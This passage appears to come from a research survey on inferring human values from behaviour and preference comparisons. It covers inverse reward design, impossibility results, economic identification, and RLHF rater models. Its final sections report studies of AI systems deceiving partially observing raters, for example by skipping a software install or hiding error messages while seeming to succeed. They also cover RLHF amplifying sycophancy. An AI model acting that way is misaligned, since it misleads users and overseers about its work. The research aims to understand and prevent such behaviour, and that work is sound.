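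*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to compare listeners that make a fixed assumption about a speaker with one that infers it. A guide who knows which mushrooms are good gives a tourist one piece of advice, either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of what a feature is worth, such as "spotted is +1". The best advice depends on the guide's *horizon*, the number of mushroom patches the guide is trying to help with. When the guide was thinking only of the current patch, a listener that assumed a longer horizon read too much into the advice and did worse than one that took it literally. A listener that inferred the horizon together with the values avoided this mistake.

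### Later tests with people

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, then tried the mushroom task on people. Ninety-nine participants acted as guides and gave 2,772 pieces of advice to tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The researchers measured how much reward each kind of listener would earn, on average, in patches the guide hadn't seen:

| Listener | Average reward |
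|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 |
| Infers the guide's horizon | 0.94 |

Every listener that assumed a helpful guide did better than the literal one, even with a fixed horizon that was often wrong. The literal listener is much cruder than Milli and Dragan's literal robot, so the two results are less opposed than they look. Told to pick a spotted green mushroom, the literal listener does so if it can and otherwise picks at random. It learns nothing about what makes a mushroom good, whereas Milli and Dragan's robot infers values from every step it sees.

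The results for each kind of advice fit this explanation. The listener that inferred the horizon did 0.42 better than the literal listener on instructions but 0.07 worse on descriptions, which already give some information about values. Its model of a helpful guide allowed for exaggeration, such as calling a feature +2 when it was worth +1, if that would lead the tourist to better mushrooms, but real guides almost always told the truth. Assuming a more strategic person did some harm where the literal reading was already informative.

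Human observers seem to run less risk than Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot. *Communication in Action* also reports an experiment in which people watched the tile routes and judged which colours were safe. Watching someone who was teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and being told that the person was communicating multiplied them by 1.14. If a false belief in teaching were harmful, this message should have helped with the teachers' routes and hurt with the others, but its effect did not differ significantly between the two. The message may have made people pay closer attention, and observers were free to ignore it when a route didn't look like teaching.

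A learner can benefit more easily from expecting to be taught when designers control both the teacher and the learner. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained artificial teachers to give unambiguous demonstrations and artificial learners to interpret them. Suppose a red and a green block are side by side, and the goal is to have the blue block next to the green one. Moving the blue block over could also mean that it belongs next to the red one, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. Pairs trained this way learned faster than ordinary pairs, especially from few demonstrations. Designers can't train real people this way to match a robot's model of them.

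All of these studies assume that the person wants the learner to succeed. But people who rate a shared AI system's answers may want different things from it, and a rater can then gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In its example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that none of them cares about. A system that takes every rating as sincere is vulnerable to this. Milli and Dragan's proof does not cover this case, because the rater's strategy improves only the rater's own payoff.

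## When can no amount of behaviour separate values from mistakes?

A learner that allows people to be biased, helpful or strategic has to work out from their behaviour which of these they are. Sometimes it can't, even with unlimited data. In the snack-and-salad example, a learner with a free parameter for present bias recovered a person's values from three kinds of choice. The third kind, between the snack now and something known to be worth 4 to her, may be hard to arrange. Without it, the learner has only the log-odds of her taking the snack on the spot and a day ahead:

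- u − b·v = 1 (on the spot)
- b·u − b·v = −2 (a day ahead)

Here *u* is the value of the snack, *v* the value of the salad, and *b* the weight she gives to later benefits. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, and very different people fit both of them exactly:

| Weight on later benefits | Snack | Salad | Salad's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 13.75 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

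All three people take the snack 73% of the time when they choose on the spot and 12% of the time when they order ahead. A learner could therefore never tell which row describes a person by observing more choices of these two kinds.

The learner can still infer that the salad is better, because the second equation gives it a lead of 2/b, which is positive for any positive weight b she gives to later benefits. If that weight is at most 1, the lead is at least 2. The simple model did worse, because it put the snack ahead when most of the choices were made on the spot. But the lead has no upper limit. If the salad takes her 5 extra units of effort, a machine should get it for her if the weight is 0.2 and leave it if the weight is 0.8.

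### The same behaviour from any values

The snack example allows for only one kind of mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer if it allowed for every kind. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes her biases and false beliefs. They assume that the learner already knows her whole policy, so observing more of her behaviour would give it no new information. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if together they produce it.

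The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

Here are three compatible explanations of someone who eats a snack every afternoon, or of anyone else:

- She values nothing and acts from fixed habit.
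- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A machine that used the second explanation would help her repeat all her mistakes, while one that used the third would try to stop her from doing anything she now does. A fourth explanation reverses both her real values and her real planner, so that she hates everything she seems to love and is expert at getting what she hates.

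Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. The learner can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

In Lang and Forré's terms, a human model that allows every planner is sure to cover the truth, but it is as far from complete as a model can be. A Bayesian learner therefore needs a prior over planners as well as reward functions. Without a prior over planners, it can't calculate how likely the human's behaviour is under a given reward function.

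### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and machine learning often escapes similar impossibility results in this way. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, known as their *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument has four steps:

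1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy and takes almost no extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to build any of the three explanations listed above. They are therefore among the shortest compatible pairs.
3. Reversing both the real planner and the real values barely changes the length, since it just swaps "maximise" for "minimise" and turns rewards into costs.
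4. A pair that most people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

The last step is a conjecture. The supporting example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of a person's social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need many such details. It would also depend on who was judging, because people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to some well-known puzzles are rational.

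The argument depends on this conjecture more than it first appears. The proof counts two pairs as tied if their lengths differ by less than some constant. But a learner that halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit of program would favour a pair by about a million to one over another that was 20 bits longer. If the reasonable pair turned out to be the shortest, such a learner could strongly favour it over the three strange ones. The reversed pair would remain a problem, since it need not be any longer than the real one. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable to use.

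Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and which observation alone can't supply. People seem to have such assumptions already, since the theorem applies to them too and yet they often agree about each other's mistakes. For example, most people assume that someone who keeps losing at chess was trying to win. A learner would also need such an assumption to choose between the values that Sadoff and colleagues' shoppers showed when they ordered and those they showed at the door.

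The theorem covers planners that no psychologist would find plausible, and a designer can exclude them. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and think there are many options between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming only that the truth is simple.

### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions.

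The first algorithm assumes that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the network to imitate her in those tasks, then freezes the network. In each new task, it adjusts the reward function until the network's behaviour matches hers.

The second algorithm doesn't need any known rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then infers her rewards, and finally adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour better.

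The researchers tested both on simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One person was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or tempted by nearby rewards, with or without foreseeing the temptation. Each also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. The learner saw 8,000 policies from each person, and the first algorithm knew the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The scores show how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards:

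| Learner | All twelve people | Optimal person | Tempted, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67% | 87% | 53% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| First algorithm (some known rewards) | 90% | 87% | 99% |
| Second algorithm (close to optimal) | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Second algorithm without its optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 72% | 98% | 48% |

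(The tempted person in the last column doesn't foresee the temptation.)

When the second algorithm did not start with an optimal planner, it could not distinguish a person who pursues rewards from one who avoids them, and it earned almost no reward. This is an example of the impossibility result in an ordinary training run. With the optimal start, or with known rewards, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one.

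Shah and colleagues were still disappointed because the network only approximates planning, which lowered its score for the optimal person by about ten percentage points compared with an exact calculation. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation did very well on most of the people without noise, but it scored below 10% on two of the noisy ones, so on average it did worse than either algorithm.

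The gains may also have been small because many of the biases did little to hinder learning in these mazes. The network trained to assume optimality scored about as well on most of the biased people whose behaviour had no noise as on the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that assumes a person is optimal can work out which square is best as long as she eventually reaches it. The largest gain came with people who were both tempted and noisy, and only the first algorithm achieved it. Real people would be harder to learn from, since nobody provides thousands of complete policies along with the rewards behind them.

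### Impatience or enjoyment

Economists face the same problem when they study decisions with long-term consequences, such as when to leave school or retire. A student might value a year of study itself at −3 but expect it to add 5 to the value of the following year. With a discount factor of 0.9, studying is worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 to her, so she chooses it 82% of the time if her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a rationality coefficient of 1. Another student who never thinks about the future but values the year itself at 1.5 would also choose it 82% of the time.

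The difference appears if employers stop paying more for the qualification. The first student will then study only 5% of the time, while the second will carry on as before. A government that confused the two would badly misjudge the effects of a reform, and a machine built to help them would give at least one of them the wrong advice if it made the same mistake.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that a researcher who knows how often people make each choice in each situation can infer what they value only after fixing the discount rate, the distribution of the random noise, and the value of one option that serves as a reference point. Each way of fixing these gives exactly one set of values, which fits the choices perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar credit the economist Charles Manski with the result that someone who plans ahead can always be replaced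 in the model by someone who ignores the future.

Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) observe that most work on what such choices reveal had until recently treated the discount rate, and everything else except the payoffs, as known. Assuming a discount rate makes the values look identified, but they are only as reliable as that assumption. A perfect fit is no evidence for it, because every other discount rate would have fitted the choices just as well.

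### Boxes of money

Attitudes to risk raise a similar question. People often pay more than $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and less than $22.50 for a 90% chance of it. With losses, the pattern reverses. *Prospect theory*, the best-known account of such choices, attributes this to people giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But a value learner also needs to determine whether the pattern belongs in the reward function, as a taste a machine should respect, or in the planner, as a mistake the machine should correct.

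Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to find out by removing the risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and ten that were empty. In a lottery, the person receives the contents of one box picked at random. In what he calls a *mirror*, she receives the average of all the boxes, which here is $22.50. Because that amount is certain, valuing the mirror at anything else is a mistake, whatever she feels about risk.

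In the main experiment, 184 people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. The pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in one kind of task also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for a preference about risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something complicated, and that policy should not treat it as a preference.

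Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to confusion about the experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the typical person valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with the lotteries. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can also produce the pattern. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue the $2.50 mirror 90% of the time and undervalue the $22.50 one just as often.

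Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuations of the mirrors still show the pattern, about three-quarters of the errors in valuing them run in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with the lotteries survives. He also says the questions were meant to train people, whose error rate fell as they worked through them. But a minority of careless people would shift the average without moving the median, and most of their errors would run in the predicted direction. The average and the direction of the errors therefore don't rule out Simonsohn's explanation.

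Later experiments count against the strong version of Oprea's claim. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments, with more than 4,000 people, on two other patterns, one of which was reluctance to take small gambles. Both patterns remained strong in risky tasks but became much weaker when people understood that a task involved no risk. The researchers also tried to detect mistakes by asking people how confident they were in their choices. Comparison with riskless tasks implied that the patterns were mistakes, but low confidence implied that people were mistaken when they did *not* show them. Bernheim and colleagues found that neither method was reliable, partly because people often reported low confidence when they only meant that the gamble might turn out badly.

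Part of the dispute is about words. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but denies that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the theory, had called such behaviour irrational and traced it to general features of perception. Oprea uses "preference" for what is good for a person by her own standards, while most economists use it for whatever her choices reveal. A value learner that treats whatever her choices reveal as what is good for her puts the whole planner into the reward function.

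### What can narrow the answer

Mirrors, like the third kind of snack choice, are tasks where the researcher already knows the best answer. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration rounds and Shah and colleagues' first algorithm also rely on such tasks. The learner uses them to find out what mistakes a person makes when her goal is known, then assumes that she makes the same mistakes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The assumption is also hard to check. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a researcher can't judge whether a riskless task is a fair match for a risky one by seeing whether people behave alike in both, because the riskless task was meant to answer that question.

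Another remedy is to watch people in more varied situations. This works well if the person always acts optimally. Seeing her in every possible environment would then determine her rewards, except for differences that don't matter, such as their overall scale. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that it may not work when the planner is unknown. Reversing both a person's values and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged in every environment.

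Offering varied choices is more useful once the designers have limited the mistakes they allow for. In the snack example, they could offer half a snack now against a whole salad whose benefit comes later. If half a snack is worth half as much as a whole one, the log-odds of taking the half snack are u/2 − b·v. The person with a weight of 0.2 would take it 29% of the time, the one with 0.5 would take it 12% of the time, and the one with 0.8 almost never would. This choice distinguishes people whom the first two kinds of choice could not.

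But the assumption about half a snack now matters a great deal. If the first few bites are the best, half a snack might be worth 4 when a whole one is worth 6. The real person, whose weight is 0.5, would then take the half snack 27% of the time. A learner that assumed it was worth exactly half as much as a whole one would fit all three kinds of choice perfectly, but it would infer a weight of 0.25 and a lead of 8 for the salad, twice the true lead.

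Economists often assume an *exclusion restriction*, meaning that something affects a person's future without affecting how much she values an option now. In the studying example, suppose a second group of students also dislikes studying by 3 but would gain only 3 from it the following year. For them, studying is worth −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, so they choose it 43% of the time. The two groups' log-odds of studying differ by 1.8 and their future gains differ by 2, so the discount rate must be 1.8/2 = 0.9. The learner can then work out that both groups dislike studying by 3.

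Magnac and Thesmar prove a general version of this result, which holds only if the two futures differ. A researcher with a single restriction cannot tell from behaviour that it is false. If the second group disliked studying by only 2, the learner would infer a discount rate of 0.4 and conclude that the students were very impatient. With two or more restrictions, the researcher can check whether they all imply the same rate.

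One restriction may also leave more than one possible discount rate. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, report that a restriction on immediate payoffs generally narrows the discount rate to a finite list of values. More than one value can fit because the rate enters the equation more than once when consequences last several years. For example, if studying brings one group 5 more than another next year and 5 less the year after, the log-odds differ by 5γ − 5γ², where γ is the discount rate. A difference of 0.8 fits both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, so the students could be very impatient or fairly patient.

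Present bias makes the problem harder because it adds unknowns. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied women's decisions about whether to get a mammogram. Their model has an ordinary discount rate, a present bias, and a number for how much of that bias people foresee. They argued that exclusion restrictions could identify all three, along with people's values, for almost every dataset the model could produce, as long as there were more equations than unknowns.

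Abbring and Daljord show that the proof doesn't support this. When a model has more equations than unknowns, it can't produce most conceivable datasets. The theorem that Fang and Wang relied on covers almost all conceivable datasets, but the exceptions include every dataset the model can produce, and those are the only ones that matter. The criticism leaves open whether present bias is identified in Fang and Wang's model.

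To show why counting equations isn't enough, Abbring and Daljord give an example with two unknown numbers and three measurements, each equal to the sum of the two numbers. There are more equations than unknowns, but no dataset can reveal either number separately. The same could happen with the snack and the salad. Designers looking for a third equation might ask the person to order two days ahead as well as one. If she gives every later benefit the same weight, the log-odds are again b·u − b·v, and the salad's lead could still be anything from 2 upwards.

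## Which preference models fit people's comparisons, and what do the wrong ones teach an AI?

Comparisons can be as ambiguous as actions. A rater may prefer one video clip of a robot to another because of what the robot achieved during the clip or because of where it ended up. She may prefer one chatbot answer to another because it is true or because it agrees with her.

### Two ways to judge a clip

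The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made, is that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour. (This is regret in a clip, not the regret of a policy learned from wrong values.) When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

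best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end).

A delivery van loses 1 for every move and is five moves from its destination. In one clip it moves two squares closer, and in another, two squares further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The best total from the start is −5. The van that moved closer can still get −3 from there, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The van that moved away can get only −7 from there, so its regret is 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the van that moved closer 98% of the time.

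The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model favours the car that is about to crash, because the scrape is the only damage in either clip.

The partial return and regret models have the same free parameters, those of the reward function, but the regret model assumes a more able rater. She has to know the best course of action from every position, whereas under partial return she only has to add up the rewards in what she sees.

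### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify such a function in three situations.

If people never make mistakes and judge clips by partial return, a machine can fail to learn from their comparisons which action is best. Suppose the choice is between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the machine can't learn from her choices whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret would prefer even a losing gamble to the safe option if the prize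 were 11, because gambling was the right decision.

Another case is a task that can end early. If the van's reward for each move rises from −1 to 1, the van does best by never arriving. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the partial-return model predicts the same choices between them as before. Random mistakes in people's choices don't help distinguish the two rewards, although they would reveal the size of the prize in the gamble.

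In the last case, each clip shows only one step, so the discount rate has no effect on the comparisons, though it can change which policy is best.

### A delivery van and some sheep

Knox and colleagues studied how people judge clips by asking online participants to compare clips of a van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. The researchers taught everyone these payoffs, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

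They also fitted a model with three free weights, for the best total from the start, the reward in the clip and the best total from the end. It contains both of the other models as special cases. They tested every model on comparisons left out of the fitting. The last column converts each average log loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to a person's actual answer:

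| Model | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the richer model did better than both. With the weight on reward in the clip set to 1, the van's end position had a weight of 0.94 and its starting position had a weight of −0.53. The regret model requires these weights to be 1 and −1, and the partial-return model requires both to be 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it collected, but they allowed for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model assumes. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

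Knox and colleagues then used the comparisons to train vans. With a few hundred comparisons or more, both learners always found nearly optimal behaviour, while with fewer the regret learner succeeded more often. But the partial-return learner relied on clips the researchers had added in which the van finished early. These clips show whether an extra move is good or bad. Without them, the partial-return learner scored −12.7 and the regret learner scored 0.999, on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is random driving.

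### Training each learner on the other's data

Knox and colleagues also tested which mistake is worse. They created 100 random versions of the delivery task and simulated people who judged by partial return or by regret. They then trained the learner that assumed partial return on comparisons from people who judged by regret, and the learner that assumed regret on comparisons from people who judged by partial return. The learner that assumed partial return did better.

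The learner that assumed a less able person was therefore safer when wrong, much as Milli and Dragan's literal robot was safer than their pedagogic one. Knox and colleagues aren't worried by this result, because real people don't seem to judge by partial return. Their human data support that view for the delivery task, where the regret model described people's judgements more accurately and led to better learned behaviour. The difference in safety matters more to a designer who doesn't know how people are judging.

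*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the partial-return learner does so well even when people judge by regret. In that case, it learns each action's *advantage*, the action's long-run value minus that of the best action available, and mistakes it for a reward. In the van example, moving closer has an advantage of 0 and moving away has an advantage of −2.

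This mistake can be harmless. The best action in every position has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so a machine that adds up advantages can total at most 0, and only by taking the best action every time. The machine therefore has the wrong reward function but behaves correctly. In simulations, machines learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, because an advantage immediately shows whether an action was right.

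Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores. Suppose the learner's estimates are all 1.5 too high. Moving closer now scores 1.5 and moving away scores −0.5, so a van that shuttles back and forth gains 1 on each round trip, which creates an incentive never to arrive. If the estimates are too low, a machine may rush to finish a task that it should continue. A machine that simply picks the highest-scoring action in each position avoids both problems, since adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

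Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs, and performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the machine could gain by going in a loop and whether the best policy finished the task.

They argue that this helps explain the success of language models trained on human comparisons. Developers usually have raters compare single responses, then train the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn, as if later turns didn't matter. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward for one turn, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. For example, a rater may prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because it will lead to a better answer next time. Their argument is a reinterpretation of existing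 methods, and the evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery task, not from conversations. A developer who added up the scores over a whole conversation would also face the van's problem, since the model might gain by prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that raters know what the best behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. In their model, people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward in the clip plus the reward they expect after it ends. These expectations can be wrong, and the learner infers them along with the rewards. Partial return is the special case in which the expectations are all zero.

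In the main example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it heads left. A regret learner that assumes she knows how the grid works infers that the left edge is itself rewarding. A bootstrapped learner can attribute her choice to what she expects to happen after the clip.

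Marklund and Van Roy worked out which learners would infer a reward function that matches people's goals, given unlimited comparisons of the right kind:

| How people judge clips | Partial-return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

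(The two rows for regret assume that the learner itself knows how the environment works.)

The bootstrapped learner succeeds whenever the partial-return learner does, and also when people look beyond the end of the clip. To see why the partial-return learner fails there, suppose a rater values two actions at 0 and 0.5. The first action's clip ends in a state she expects to be worth 1, and the second's ends in a state she expects to be worth −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so with β = 1 she picks the first clip 82% of the time. With enough pairs like this in the data, the partial-return learner will rank the two actions the wrong way round, even if her expectations are correct.

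The regret learner can fail when people look only at the reward in a clip. Suppose someone gets a reward of −0.1 for each step she stays in a pleasant room, 0 for the step out of it, and −1 for every step taken from the unpleasant room next door. When she compares single steps, she prefers leaving the pleasant room to staying. A regret learner assumes that she has taken the consequences into account, so it sends her to the unpleasant room.

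Extra flexibility doesn't help the bootstrapped learner when people judge by regret and have false beliefs. Such people also consider what they think was possible from the start of the clip, and the model has no term for that. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding one. The delivery data give some reason to do so, because people's weight on the start, −0.53, is about halfway between the bootstrapped model's 0 and the regret model's −1.

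The richer model also needs a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, though only one understood how the robot could move. The learner inferred the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error in the rewards to a tenth of their range. At ten seconds each, those comparisons would take a real person more than 40 hours. Learning was slower when expectations influenced people's choices more, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because the rater's expectations then cancel out. A designer who can choose the clips can therefore reduce the need for a richer model.

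### What raters think the machine can do

A rater may understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge how well the machine can perform in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If raters prefer it because they overestimate how well the car drives, training may produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls off.

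The researchers tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The simulated machine had a fixed tendency to make random moves, and simulated raters judged its behaviour using their own estimate of that tendency. The training method made no allowance for errors in the estimate. The average returns after training were:

| Raters' estimate of random moves | Machine: 0% | Machine: 10% | Machine: 30% | Machine: 50% |
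|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate estimates gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the other, where 10% of the machine's moves were random, raters who thought none were did better than raters who were right. Averaged over the mismatched cases, underestimating the machine lowered its return by 3.3 compared with accurate estimates, while overestimating it lowered the return by only 0.9. This difference comes from a single small grid, and a more dangerous cliff could reverse it.

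Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices. Before comparing clips of a self-driving car, one group watched a video of it driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The researchers recruited 259 people, but kept 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing. They analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence.

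People who saw the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that raters' beliefs about a machine can change their choices, but not that those beliefs are usually wrong. The result is also harder to interpret because the study discarded less confident answers, and the videos may have affected people's confidence. The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the machine's current behaviour, which would correct their beliefs without adding anything to the learner's model.

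### Raters who see only part of what happened

Showing raters more is harder when an AI system does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes two ways that training can go wrong when raters see only part of the work. In *deceptive inflation*, the system appears to do better by making raters overestimate its work more. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its work. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what comes next. It proves that the trained policy must do at least one of these if it is worse than the best policy and the best policy doesn't look best to the raters.

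One of its examples is a system that installs software. A successful installation normally leaves the log empty, and so does skipping the job. The system can also produce a long log that proves the software was installed, but the user dislikes reading it.

Suppose that the software is worth 10 points, an error message subtracts 1, reading the long log after a success subtracts 2, and half of all attempts succeed. After seeing an empty log, a trusting rater is 90% sure that the installation worked, while a suspicious one is only 10% sure.

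| What the system does | True average value | Value to a trusting rater | Value to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the job | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Installs with a normal log | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Installs with a long log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A learner that takes ratings at face value would skip the job for the trusting rater, which is called deceptive inflation. For the suspicious rater, it would produce the long log, which is called overjustification. The paper's simulations of this task gave the same results. When the researchers gave the learner the rater's true beliefs, it chose the best policy, the normal log, in both cases.

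A learner with a correct model of the rater can still learn the wrong reward function. In another example, the system can hide any error messages while it installs a graphics package. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the system was hiding errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the ratings. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors can therefore fit the ratings as well as the true one does. In one simulation, a learner with the correct model still chose to hide errors.

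The paper also describes a case in which some of the reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than taking the ratings at face value. A richer and more accurate human model can therefore do more harm than a simple one if too many explanations fit the data. The paper proves that when only one explanation fits, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

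### How a taste for agreement grows

Raters can also reward the wrong thing even when they see everything. Chatbots often agree with a user's mistaken belief, which is called *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the finished system.

For example, suppose that 60% of the time, raters pick an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it. A Bradley–Terry learner with β = 1 will score agreement ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than correction. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees with 30% of such mistakes before training on this score. In the standard theory, this training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*t* × score), where *t* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If all agreeing answers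 have the same score, and so do all corrections, the chatbot will agree with 39% of mistakes at *t* = 1, 76% at *t* = 5 and 96% at *t* = 10.

The Bradley–Terry model fits these raters perfectly, so checking how well it predicts their choices wouldn't reveal the problem. Assuming a lower β wouldn't reveal it either, and would make the inferred score gap larger.

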